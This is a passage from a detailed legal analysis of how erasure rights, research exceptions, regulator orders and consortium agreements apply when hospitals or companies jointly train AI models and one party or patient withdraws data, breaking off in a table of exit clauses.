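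How much the cost of retraining should matter is disputed. On a strict reading of the GDPR, an operator must fully retrain the model whatever the cost. The wording gives this reading some support, because the duties to inform other users and recipients refer to cost or disproportionate effort, while the duty to erase in Article 17(1) has no such limit. But the CNIL weighs erasure against the operator's freedom to conduct a business, and *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) proposes proportionality as the guiding principle, with stronger remedies for graver harms. The paper recommends exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and filters for everyday safety. It also doubts that filters and approximate methods fully satisfy the right to erasure, and warns that traces may remain even after unlearning has met its technical standard.

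Some large companies follow a simpler practice. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, by Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, describes privacy teams that delete the source data everywhere, exclude the person from all future training and leave existing models alone. Kota argues that an operator can guarantee and audit exclusion today, while unlearning is not yet reliable enough for compliance. The argument applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model doesn't memorise or leak data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider a planned retraining. Kota acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested the position.

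This practice is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's default, and part of Kota's reasoning doesn't apply to hospitals. Kota holds that one person's influence is diluted across billions of parameters. But a record's influence is diluted by other records, and the CNIL treats a high ratio of parameters to data as a warning sign. In a delirium model trained on 10,000 records, one unusual patient may have considerable influence. Such a model also takes little compute to retrain and its data are sensitive, so the hospitals would struggle to show that retraining was disproportionate. The operator of a very large language model has a much better case for refusing a request about one old forum post.

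### What the EU may change

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but none of them is law yet. The proposed Article 88c would confirm that operators can rely on a legitimate interest to develop and use AI. A document of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists an unconditional right to object among the proposal's safeguards. Under the current Article 21, a person needs reasons relating to their own situation to object, and an operator can override those reasons.

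Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the governments opposed the new article in April 2026. On 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of it, now called Article 88bis, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions will follow. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks in Parliament paused over a split in the largest political group.

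Three parts of the Council's text bear on shared models:

- **The right to object.** According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the right in Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. The privacy group noyb, in its article *AI* (2026), calls the reference to Article 21 an empty safeguard because that article would apply without it.
- **Leftover sensitive data.** An operator that finds health data or similar information among its training data by accident would have to delete it. If that is technically impossible, the operator would have to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The law would then accept output suppression in place of erasure, but only for data that the operator did not set out to collect. The five hospitals collect health data on purpose, so this would not help them.
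- **Coded data.** The definition of personal data would stay as it is, as White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, also notes. But data with the names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. A university that received the hospitals' coded records without the key, and trained a model for its own purposes, might then owe the patients nothing.

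### Deletion rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. The best-known state law, California's Consumer Privacy Act, lets people ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. The business must also pass the request on to its service providers and to companies it sold the information to or shared it with, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

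California's legislature has partly answered whether a model can contain personal information, the question that divided Hamburg and the EDPB. Under state law since January 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A language model that repeats someone's address therefore contains personal information, although the law doesn't explain how an operator should remove it. The state's regulations let a business comply with a deletion request by anonymising or aggregating the information instead of erasing it, and an operator could argue that training does this.

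This right does little for hospital patients. The act covers for-profit businesses above a certain size and largely exempts medical records that fall under federal health privacy rules. Those rules let patients see and correct their records but give them no right to deletion. A patient who authorised a research use can revoke the authorisation in writing, except where the hospital has already acted on it. Hospitals that have already trained the model can argue that this exception applies.

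### Orders to destroy a whole model

A regulator can require far more than a patient can. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has several times made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

The best-known case is the FTC's against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had combined millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets to train its software. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of deactivated users and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

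In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data that their weight-loss app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The FTC imposed similar terms on the education platform Edmodo in 2023. Later that year it went further with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built with them, and tell third parties to do the same.

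Such an order requires the company to destroy the whole model, including what it learned from lawful data. Everalbum had to destroy its software even though much of the training data came from public collections. If a company ran the joint delirium model and hospital E had deceived its 500 patients about how it would use their records, an order like Everalbum's would make the company destroy the model, even though 95 per cent of the training records were lawful. Hospitals A to D did nothing wrong, but they would have no say in the settlement's terms because they were not parties to it. The FTC generally has no power over non-profit hospitals, but it does have power over a company that runs a model for them. All these companies accepted the terms in settlements, so the cases don't show how a court would treat an innocent contributor who objected.

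European authorities can also order a model's destruction, but the EDPB describes this as the last step in a sequence. An authority may impose a fine, temporarily limit the use of the data, or order the operator to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. Where that is impossible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. It can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The authority can act without a complaint from a patient.

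The EDPB suggests judging whether a measure is proportionate by considering the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. The list omits the interests of other parties who behaved lawfully, but it is open-ended, and a consortium could argue that those interests belong on it.

The EDPB expects an organisation that adopts someone else's model, such as a hospital that joins later, to check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully if the model still contains personal data. The check should be stricter where the risks are higher, and should cover whether an authority or court has already found a breach. If the developer has truly anonymised the model, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, and the earlier breach should not affect that use.

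### What a hospital can claim for itself

Hospital A's new board, which wants the hospital's data removed although no patient has complained, has none of the rights described so far. It could tell patients that they may withdraw their consent, but each patient would have to choose freely, and many wouldn't bother. The board's own claim will usually have to come from the training agreement, which may not cover removal.

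Some contributors can also rely on copyright. It protects original expression but not facts, so a hospital has little claim over a table of blood pressures and diagnoses, while the romance authors' guild starts from a much stronger position. The authors would still have to show that the model contains copies of their books, and two courts reached opposite results on that question within a week in November 2025.

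In London's High Court, the picture agency Getty Images argued that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge rejected this because the model's parameters neither store nor reproduce the photographs. In Munich, a regional court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German collecting society for music. Simple prompts had made OpenAI's models produce the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the parameters, and that this counts as reproduction even if the model holds them only as probabilities.

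These are first-instance rulings under different national laws, and the evidence also differed. The Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced lyrics on request, while the London judge found that the model in her case had never stored the pictures. A romance author has a case like GEMA's if the model reproduces her chapters nearly verbatim, but she would probably lose if her books only helped it learn how such novels are written.

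Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's factory data may qualify more easily than a hospital's patient records. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a court can order the destruction of goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully used secret. Whether a trained model counts as "goods" is unsettled. A departing party would have more trouble showing that the others used its secret unlawfully. Hospital A agreed to the training, so it would have a claim only if the others went beyond the agreement, for example by selling the model to an insurer when the agreement restricted it to patient care.

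## What happens when one party must delete and another must keep?

The right to erasure has exceptions, and they are harder to apply when several parties share a model. Hospital A may have to delete a patient's record that hospital B needs as evidence in a lawsuit, while hospital C's patients rely on the model trained partly on that record. A single hospital's legal department would weigh these reasons against each other, but in a consortium the duties to delete and to keep often fall on different parties, and neither can give the other orders.

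### The legal exceptions

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lets an operator refuse erasure as far as it needs the data for one of five purposes: free expression, which rarely matters to hospitals; a legal obligation or official task; public health; research and archiving; or legal claims.

The legal obligation must come from EU or national law, so a hospital that has to keep a record because a New York court ordered it can't use this exception. It would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, which needs no such statute, only a real need for the data in bringing or defending a claim. The public health exception's ground for the safety of healthcare and medical devices also needs a basis in EU or national law. That ground could suit a consortium whose patients depend on a model, but hospitals can't create the legal basis by agreeing among themselves that the model is important.

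An exception to the duty to delete covers only the purpose that justifies it, so a hospital that keeps a record for a lawsuit can't go on training with it. The GDPR calls the state between full use and deletion "restriction". An operator may store restricted data but needs the person's consent for any other use, except for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. In some disputes a patient can demand restriction, and a hospital may also choose it. Restricted storage is therefore the obvious compromise when one party must delete and another must keep.

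### Duties to keep records

Several laws oblige hospitals and manufacturers to keep records.

| Rule | What to keep | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs the system generates automatically | Six months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Technical documentation | Ten years after the last device goes on the market, 15 for implants |
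| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | The trial's master file | 25 years after the trial ends |
| German Civil Code | Treatment records | Ten years after treatment ends |

Neither the AI Act nor the device rules require a consortium to keep a withdrawn patient's training record. The technical documentation must describe the origin and characteristics of the training data, which the hospitals can still do after deleting one record. The duty to keep logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the AI Act does not change the GDPR. An operator therefore has a weak case for using these duties to refuse erasure from a training set. The German rule does cover the patient's own data, but only in the chart that the hospital keeps for treatment.

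The rules for clinical trials are stricter. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in 2008, data collected before a participant withdraws from an FDA-regulated trial stay in the study database, and the consent form cannot offer to remove them. The participant can decide only about further follow-up. If they refuse it, the investigator may no longer consult their medical records for the study but may still use public sources such as death registers.

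The FDA's reason is that people often leave a trial because the treatment harms them or doesn't work. Suppose 100 people take a drug and 20 develop liver damage. If 15 of them withdraw and the sponsor deletes their data, the database has 5 cases among 85 people, and the recorded rate falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. In other federally funded research, by contrast, the US health department's Office for Human Research Protections lets investigators destroy a participant's data on request. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation resembles the FDA's rule in that withdrawal doesn't affect the use of data obtained earlier with consent.

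This reasoning probably doesn't cover a model. If hospitals run a trial to test a sepsis model, the trial results must stay complete to be trustworthy. But the records used to train the model beforehand are not trial results, so leaving one out doesn't hide a side effect, although it may change the model.

### When erasure would "seriously impair" research

A consortium that builds a model as a research project will probably rely on the research exception. It applies only if the operator has adopted the safeguards that Article 89 requires, such as coded data, and erasure is likely to make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) gives the fullest account of that condition. The Board adopted this draft on 15 April and opened it to public comment.

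The EDPB wants the controller to assess each request separately and show that it strictly needs that person's data. Erasing one person's data will seldom seriously harm a study of many people. A refusal is easier to justify when the study has few participants and each one strongly affects the result, or when researchers are following a trend over many years and the request arrives before they have finished. Researchers who expect to refuse requests should tell participants in advance.

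In the draft's worked example, a research institute studies the history of an open-source program through a record of every change, which names the developers. One developer has since changed his first name and asks the institute to delete an entry under his old name. The institute may refuse, because its research has to show who contributed what at each point.

The delirium consortium would struggle to meet this test. Losing one record in 10,000 will not seriously impair anything, and Chen and Shu's simulated hospitals lost little accuracy even when a whole party left. The hospitals' best argument concerns rare conditions. If only a dozen patients in the dataset had one, losing any of their records would matter. But such patients are also the easiest to recognise. In its advice on objections, the EDPB names a rare disease as a personal circumstance that a controller should consider, because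 it may identify someone even in coded data. Rarity therefore supports both the hospitals' case for keeping a record and the patient's case for deleting it, and the draft has no rule for deciding between them.

Judging requests one at a time also makes the outcome depend on their order. If a study needs at least 9,000 of its 10,000 records, the first thousand people who ask should succeed, and the hospitals may refuse the next. Two patients with equally good reasons would get different answers because one wrote a week later.

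The rule for objections is looser. A controller may reject an objection to research if it needs the data for a task in the public interest, and the EDPB would extend this to private bodies whose own legitimate interest coincides with a public one. Article 89(2) also lets countries limit the rights to access, correct and restrict data and to object to their use, but not the right to erasure. Denmark, Finland and Italy, among others, have used this power, so patients in a consortium that spans several countries may have different rights depending on their hospital.

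### Who answers for the research

The draft also gives an example of how to divide responsibility among several bodies. University hospitals, a drug company and a research institute study a lymphoma treatment. Each hospital keeps its own records, and the partners can query all of them through a common interface, much as in a federation. A steering committee on which every partner has an equal vote runs the database. The EDPB regards all the partners, including the drug company, as joint controllers because they wrote the research protocol together and the data are inseparable for the research. When some partners later start a smaller project, only they share responsibility for it.

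Funding a study or advising on its protocol doesn't make an organisation a controller. A hospital that signs up to a finished protocol may be only a processor. So the five founding hospitals would share the decision to refuse an erasure request, while a sixth that joined later on fixed terms might have to carry out a decision it had no part in.

Equal votes on the steering committee don't settle a disagreement about one patient's erasure request. If three hospitals want to rely on the research exception and two want to erase the data, the patient can still bring the request to any of the five. The EDPB's example doesn't include a rule for resolving the disagreement.

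### What the consultation disputed

Researchers complained most directly about the high threshold for refusing deletion. In *Response to Public consultation on EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, Andersen (2026), who leads prostate cancer projects in Norway, points out that the GDPR's test is whether data are "necessary" and that the Board added "strictly". Andersen fears that cautious administrators will treat the stricter wording as the law. The Board can reply that the EU's Court of Justice reads exceptions narrowly, and the draft guidelines cite the Court's judgments. It is harder to answer Andersen's second question, which concerns consent. Many privacy experts tell researchers to delete everything once a participant withdraws consent, but the research exception does not distinguish consent from other legal grounds. Andersen wants the Board to confirm that the threshold for refusing is the same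 whatever the legal ground.

Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026*, point out that deleting one record changes the statistics and model parameters that researchers derived from it, and may prevent anyone from repeating a published analysis exactly. They want the Board to explain when this amounts to serious impairment. They don't ask for a blanket exemption, and they reject the idea that publishing a study permanently exempts its data. They suggest that before refusing to delete data, a controller should consider restricting them, leaving them out of future analyses or keeping a single locked archive copy.

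Sant and colleagues also describe backups that nobody can edit record by record. Their remedy is to delete the record from live systems, let the backup expire on a fixed schedule, and keep a list that stops the record from returning if someone restores the backup. Every hospital in a federation needs the same precaution, since one restored backup could put the record into the next training run.

For a shared model, the most important gap in the draft Guidelines 1/2026 is that they leave open whether training a large model on personal data counts as research. Manab (2026), in *Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data for Scientific Research*, notes that the draft's only AI example is a start-up that checks an existing model for bias. Manab also objects that the controller judges whether its work is research only once, at the start. The delirium consortium could begin as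 a study and later sell its model to other hospitals. If it could still call the whole enterprise research, it could go on refusing erasure for the sake of a study that had ended. Manab proposes a fresh assessment whenever the organisation's structure, funding or commercial use changes, which would close that loophole with little extra burden on genuine researchers.

Business groups had the opposite worry. CIPL's *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026), from a think tank that more than 80 companies help fund, argues that the draft makes too many bodies joint controllers. It says a partner that holds only coded data and has no realistic way to identify anyone should not be responsible for patients' requests. Such a partner can't find the patient in its files, but it can still take part in the decision to retrain, and the patient would have one fewer organization to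 ask.

Comments on the draft closed on 25 June 2026, and in late August the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026* page still showed only responses to the consultation. On 10 November the Board adopted the final version of a related text on legitimate interests, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The research draft borrows a principle from the earlier version of that text, that a controller who must accept an objection should normally also erase the data.

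Legislators may amend the GDPR before the Board finishes the draft. The Digital Omnibus would add a definition of scientific research. Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) describes a split in the European Parliament, where some members want the definition to include developing and training AI and others want to exclude it. Wyber speaks for researchers and libraries, who would benefit from a broad definition. On 27 November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress in the governments' version and asked for further amendments before the negotiations. If the exclusion became law, the five hospitals would probably lose the research exception for training their model.

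### An opt-out that works only forwards

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation of 2025, avoids the conflict by limiting what a patient can undo. It will let researchers and companies apply for permits to use health records from across the EU in secure computing environments. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. Article 71 lets anyone opt out without giving a reason, and opt back in later. The opt-out applies only to permits granted afterwards, so existing permit holders can keep using the person's data.

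The delay can be long because a permit can last up to ten years, with a possible extension of up to ten more. If a patient opts out the day after a consortium receives its permit, the consortium may keep using the record for that whole period and has no obligation to retrain.

The regulation's preamble describes a balance between people's control over their data and researchers' need for complete and representative datasets. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical reason for not making the opt-out retroactive, which is that one person's contribution is difficult to trace and remove once a model has been developed. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, so a retroactive opt-out could have obliged every permit holder to retrain whenever anyone changed their mind. But the rule does not help patients whose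 data have already gone into a model they dislike. Countries may also allow certain public-interest uses despite an opt-out.

The EDPB cites Article 71 as an example of an unconditional right to object. It is broader than the GDPR's right to object because hospitals cannot weigh the patient's reasons, but narrower because it does not affect projects already under way. The regulation does not remove the GDPR's right to erasure, so the patient can still try to use it.

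### A court order against deletion

A clear recent case of a court overriding deletions is a copyright dispute. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in Manhattan for using its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work. They suspected that people who used it to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

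On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, in a separate place, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This included chats that users had asked it to erase and data that privacy laws required it to erase. OpenAI had previously removed deleted chats within about 30 days. Now it had to keep deleted chats from everyone on its free and ordinary paid plans, as well as data from most business customers who connected their own software to its models. The order did not affect customers with enterprise contracts or special agreements against storage. OpenAI put the logs in a restricted system that a small legal and security team could access.

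OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. The court also refused to let a user join the case to defend his own privacy, so the people whose deletions it had suspended had no representation of their own.

On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. The duty had lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI could resume deleting chats, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the publishers had flagged.

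The order covered logs, not models, so it is only a partial guide to a consortium's position. Still, it shows that a dispute between two companies can stop deletions for people who have nothing to do with it. The order was broad partly because Wang had asked OpenAI in January whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of people who wanted them deleted, and was not satisfied with the answer. A consortium of hospitals could avoid this problem if it can find one patient's data quickly, because it could then offer a court something narrower than keeping everything.

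### The patients who rely on the model

The safety of current patients is the one reason to keep data that is not clearly on the GDPR's list. It has some support in the AI Act. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) notes that high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and that their providers must reduce risks to health. Unlearning could help by removing mislabelled records, but it can also lower accuracy, and some studies suggest that removing only part of the bad data makes a model worse. The accuracy duty gives hospitals a reason to test a model after a deletion, but no right to refuse the deletion.

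Porter and colleagues propose that hospitals treat unlearning as they would any other clinical change. A hospital would list the events that trigger it, such as a patient's withdrawal, an expired licence or the discovery of biased data. For each it would write a validation plan in advance, naming the measures and patient groups to check and the loss of performance it would accept. After a request, staff would:

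1. log it and verify that the person making it has the authority to do so;
2. find every model and service that the data affected;
3. decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime, restrict it or suspend it;
4. choose a method, carry it out in a controlled environment and run the planned tests;
5. deploy the new version with notes for clinicians, or go back to the old one and refer the matter to a clinical AI safety committee.

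An acceptable loss is hard to set when some patient groups are small. Suppose the plan allows a sepsis model to miss at most 5 more cases per 100 after retraining. On 1,000 past cases of sepsis, the old model catches 60 that the new one misses, and the new one catches 40 that the old one misses. The net loss is 2 per 100, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to a loss of about 4, so the new model passes. In a minority group with 100 cases, the same proportions give 6 against 4. The estimated loss is again 2 per 100, but the interval now extends to about 8, so the model fails. It fails because the group has too few cases to rule out an unacceptable loss, not because the test showed that retraining harmed the group. The committee has to choose between protecting the patients who remain, by treating the uncertain result as a failure, and protecting the patient who left, by treating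 it as a pass.

Restoring the old version also puts the data of the patient who withdrew back into use. Porter and colleagues accept that approximate methods may not be enough when a patient withdraws consent, and that a hospital may have to retire a model that can't meet its thresholds. But a committee that can order a rollback can in practice suspend an erasure, a power the GDPR doesn't give it. At most, the committee can use the one to three months the law allows for answering a request.

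Porter and colleagues suggest a clinical AI safety lead and a designated committee but don't specify who should sit on the committee. If its only members were doctors and data scientists from the hospitals that use the model, all of them would gain from keeping the old version. Patients who use the model and people who have withdrawn data from one have different interests, so a single "patient representative" would struggle to represent both. A data protection officer could tell the committee when it lacks the right to refuse. Each hospital would also want a seat, because a loss that is small on average may be concentrated at one of them. Where a community controls the data, as in their example of an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that withdraws approval for a diabetes model, it could reasonably question why clinicians should make a decision that belongs to the community.

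### One withdrawal, four hospitals and a lawsuit

Suppose hospitals P, Q, R and S, all in Germany, rely on patients' consent to pool records and train a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient of P withdraws consent and requests erasure. Q is defending a lawsuit by the family of a man whose sepsis the model missed, and Q's lawyers have imposed a litigation hold, an instruction to keep anything that may become evidence. Tests have shown that the model can reveal some of its training records, so it contains personal data.

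| Item | Reason to delete | Reason to keep | Does restricted storage resolve the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records at P | The patient has withdrawn consent to training | German law requires P to keep the treatment chart for ten years | Yes. P keeps the chart for treatment and removes the record from the training data |
| Training snapshot, with a copy at each hospital | Consent was its only legal ground | Q may need it to defend the claim | Yes, if Q seals one copy and P, R and S delete theirs |
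| Weights of the version that missed the case | They contain personal data | Q needs them to show how the model behaved | Yes, in an archive that nobody uses for care |
| Logs of the model's warnings | Withdrawal from training doesn't normally reach them | The AI Act's six months, and Q's hold for the dead man's case | Mostly unnecessary, except for the logs under Q's hold |
| Copies in use on the wards | They contain personal data | Current patients rely on them | No. A model in restricted storage can't warn anyone |

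Restricted storage works well for evidence, which only has to exist until the court needs it. Q still has to justify keeping each item. If the family claims that the hospital ignored a warning or used the model wrongly, the archived weights and logs may be enough, and Q has no reason to keep the snapshot. If the family claims that bad training data caused the error, the snapshot becomes important, including the records of patients who have since withdrawn.

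R and S have no claim to defend in the lawsuit, so they can't keep their copies of the snapshot just in case Q needs one. But if P, R and S all delete their copies before Q has sealed its own, evidence may be lost. P therefore has to warn Q before passing on the erasure request. Q, a hospital that never treated the patient, should tell them why it is holding their record and delete it when the case ends.

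The hospitals face a different choice about the copies on the wards. They can retrain within the time the law allows, show that retraining would be disproportionate and use a filter instead, or stop using the model. If the retrained model fails its safety tests for one group of patients, the hospitals can withdraw it for that group and go back to ordinary monitoring. They can't use the danger to that group to justify keeping the old version running unless a law allows it.

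## What do joint training agreements say about a party that leaves?

The contract that the five hospitals signed before training began largely determines what hospital A's new board can achieve. Few such contracts are public, so the best evidence of what they contain is a template that many European research projects start from. Its rule for parties that leave favours those that stay.

### The European template

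DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) is a contract template for partners in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. It has been the de facto standard for years, according to *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), a notice from BayFOR, a Bavarian organisation that advises researchers on funding. Projects in every field use it, and HARMONY's *Consortium Agreement* (2026), for a group studying marine pollution, is based on one variant. The 2024 text is version 2.0. Version 2.1 followed in March 2026, and BayFOR's list of its main changes does not include any about leaving.

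The template has no special rules for trained models, so the hospitals would have to fit theirs into its general categories. "Background" is what each party brings to the project, such as data or know-how, and the parties list it in an attachment. "Results" are what the project produces. A result belongs to the party that generates it, or to several parties jointly if nobody can separate their contributions. Parameters that five hospitals trained together seem to be jointly owned results. The template's commentary on this point is mainly about patents, and it recommends a separate ownership agreement for anything commercially valuable.

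DESCA offers two versions of joint ownership. In one, each owner may use the result for non-commercial research and teaching without asking the others, and may exploit it in other ways after giving them 45 days' notice and fair compensation. In the other, each owner may exploit it freely and owes the others nothing. Neither version lets one owner make the others stop using the result. Hospital A would probably remain a joint owner after leaving, because leaving does not affect rights a party has already acquired, but joint ownership would not help its board get anything deleted.

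The board could instead try to withdraw the hospital's records from the list of background. This needs the approval of the General Assembly, where each party has one vote, so A, with 4,000 records, has no more say than E, with 500. Decisions at a meeting need two-thirds of the votes cast. If all five hospitals attend, A needs four votes, since three would be only 60 per cent. By written procedure, a majority of all parties is enough, so A needs only three. In either case, a single hospital can veto the decision by showing that it would severely affect that hospital's work, costs or other legitimate interests. An Austrian-style hospital whose own delirium model is poor would have a plausible case. After a veto, the parties must make every effort to settle the matter.

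A can't use the same veto to protect itself, because a party that asks to leave keeps its vote but may not veto decisions about its departure. As a safeguard, the commentary adds that the other parties may not impose access terms worse than the template's.

Under those terms, a party that leaves can take back little. It must go on granting access to its background and results "as if it had remained a Party for the whole duration of the Project". The General Assembly may, but need not, release it from this duty. The other parties may request access until twelve months after the project ends. If the project runs from January 2027 to December 2030 and A leaves at the end of 2028, A could still receive requests in December 2031, three years after it left.

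The commentary's reason is that a departure should not hold up the project. This makes sense for a patent or software, because the other parties have planned their work around it and the owner loses little if they keep using it. It makes less sense for patient records, because a hospital that leaves over how the others use the data would have to keep permitting that use.

In federated learning the duty is also hard to apply, because the records never left A and the others have no copy to keep using. They could argue that they need access, which for project work means that going without it would make the work impossible, delay it significantly or require significant extra resources. But it's doubtful that a right to use something could oblige a hospital that has left to keep a server running and compute updates for everyone else. The shared model is different because the others already hold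 it and probably own it jointly.

The confidentiality clause gives A a little more. For five years after the EU's final payment, each party must return or destroy confidential information when the party that disclosed it asks, and delete machine-readable copies "to the extent practically possible". If the hospitals had pooled their records and A had marked its own as confidential, the clause would cover the pooled copies. It would cover the model only if the parameters count as a copy of the records, the kind of question on which the London and Munich courts disagreed. Even then, the others could reply that removing A's contribution from a neural network is not practically possible.

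If A broke the rules by pulling out its data while still a member, the General Assembly could give it 30 days to fix the breach and then, if the breach was substantial, declare it a defaulting party and end its participation. A hospital that leaves voluntarily with the others' consent keeps access to results developed up to its departure, but a defaulting party loses that access immediately. DESCA also caps the damages parties owe each other at one or two times their share of the project's costs, but the cap does not protect a party that causes damage deliberately.

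These terms do not limit what patients can demand, because the template does not require any party to break mandatory law. If needed, the parties must also sign a separate data protection agreement, such as one between joint controllers.

### What drug companies have made public

In 2019 ten drug companies began MELLODDY, a project to train a shared model that predicts how molecules behave in laboratory tests. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* lists the ten, which also included AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK. The companies are competitors, and their data came from decades of expensive research. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, there were more than a billion data points on over 10 million small molecules. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Federated Machine Learning to Overcome the AI Scale Disadvantage*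 traces the idea to Ceulemans of Janssen, who began discussing it with other companies around 2016. Earlier attempts to pool data had stayed small because data are a competitive asset. Ceulemans argued that companies would attempt much more if each kept control of its own data.

*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* describes a neural network in two parts. The ten companies trained the first part, the trunk, together. Each company had its own second part, the head, which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's tests. No company had to reveal which tests it ran or match them to anyone else's. After each training step, a central node combined the companies' updates by secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals their total but not the individual updates.

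The platform's software enforced part of the arrangement. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* explains that the developers wrote the partners' roles into the platform as different rights and permissions, so each company controlled its own data and head by technical means as well as by contract. *MELLODDY* (2022) reports that all ten companies ended with improved models of their own. Any terms they agreed for leaving early are not public, and neither is the division of ownership in the trunk.

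The design still limits what a company could remove by leaving. It could delete its head, the part of the model most specific to its research, without affecting the other nine. But the trunk would keep whatever it had learned from the company's data, and the other nine heads would depend on that trunk. Secure aggregation makes this learning harder to remove, because nobody has a record of one company's updates to roll back. The method that persuaded competitors to join therefore leaves retraining as the only exact way to remove one company's contribution.

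MELLODDY was a three-year pilot. A fixed end date avoids some disputes about leaving, because a company that regrets joining can wait for the project to end. Members of a consortium that plans to keep improving a model indefinitely don't have that option.

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, made up of nine drug companies and the Berlin firm Apheris, deals with this by dividing its work into separate projects. Apheris supplies the federated learning software and coordinates the contracts. In the first project, five of the companies adapted OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules attach to them. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) lists AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson as founders, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda as joining in October 2025. According to Apheris, each company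 vetted the software and installed it inside its own secure systems before training.

The companies contributed more than 20,000 unpublished structures and finished in under ten weeks. They tested the shared model on 1,056 structures kept out of training. It beat the strongest public model by about 11 percentage points on one measure of accuracy, and also beat every version adapted on a single company's data. The second comparison matters more to a company considering leaving, because it means each company would do worse on its own than with the others. A company that could match the shared model alone would lose little by leaving, so its threat to leave would carry more weight.

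Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* sets out three rules that would matter if a member left. Members join each project separately, and those that take part receive the resulting model. The participating members own the weights, and a contract separates what each company brought from what the project produced. Each company decides which computations the software may run on its data. The page has no terms for a member that leaves a project midway or later wants its contribution removed, and the contracts are private.

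The network's second project, which predicts how tightly small molecules attach to proteins, shows how a company can stop contributing without a formal exit. Its four partners are AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, but not Astex and Takeda, which contributed to the first model. Neither has left the network, and their structures stay in the first model, which they partly own. The second model will also carry over what the first learned from Astex and Takeda if the partners start training from the first model's weights, but not if they start from a public model. A contract that allows members to sit out later projects should specify the starting point, because exclusion from future training means little if the new model is built from the old one.

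Less is public about hospital networks. World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* mentions one network in which the American College of Radiology, a Brazilian imaging company, Partners HealthCare, Ohio State University and Stanford Medicine trained a model on more than 130,000 images from 33,000 mammography studies. The article describes the members and the data but not who could leave or on what terms. The eight German hospitals that trained the heart-imaging model published its parameters, so an exit clause cannot make them private again.

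### Four ways to write an exit clause

A consortium has four main options for settling in advance what happens when a party leaves. They differ in who pays and whether the model forgets anything.

| Exit clause | Cost to the leaver | Cost to the parties that stay | Effect on people whose data trained the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays, and later rounds exclude the leaver | Its data go on serving a model it no longer controls | No retraining, but no new data from the leaver | Nothing is removed |
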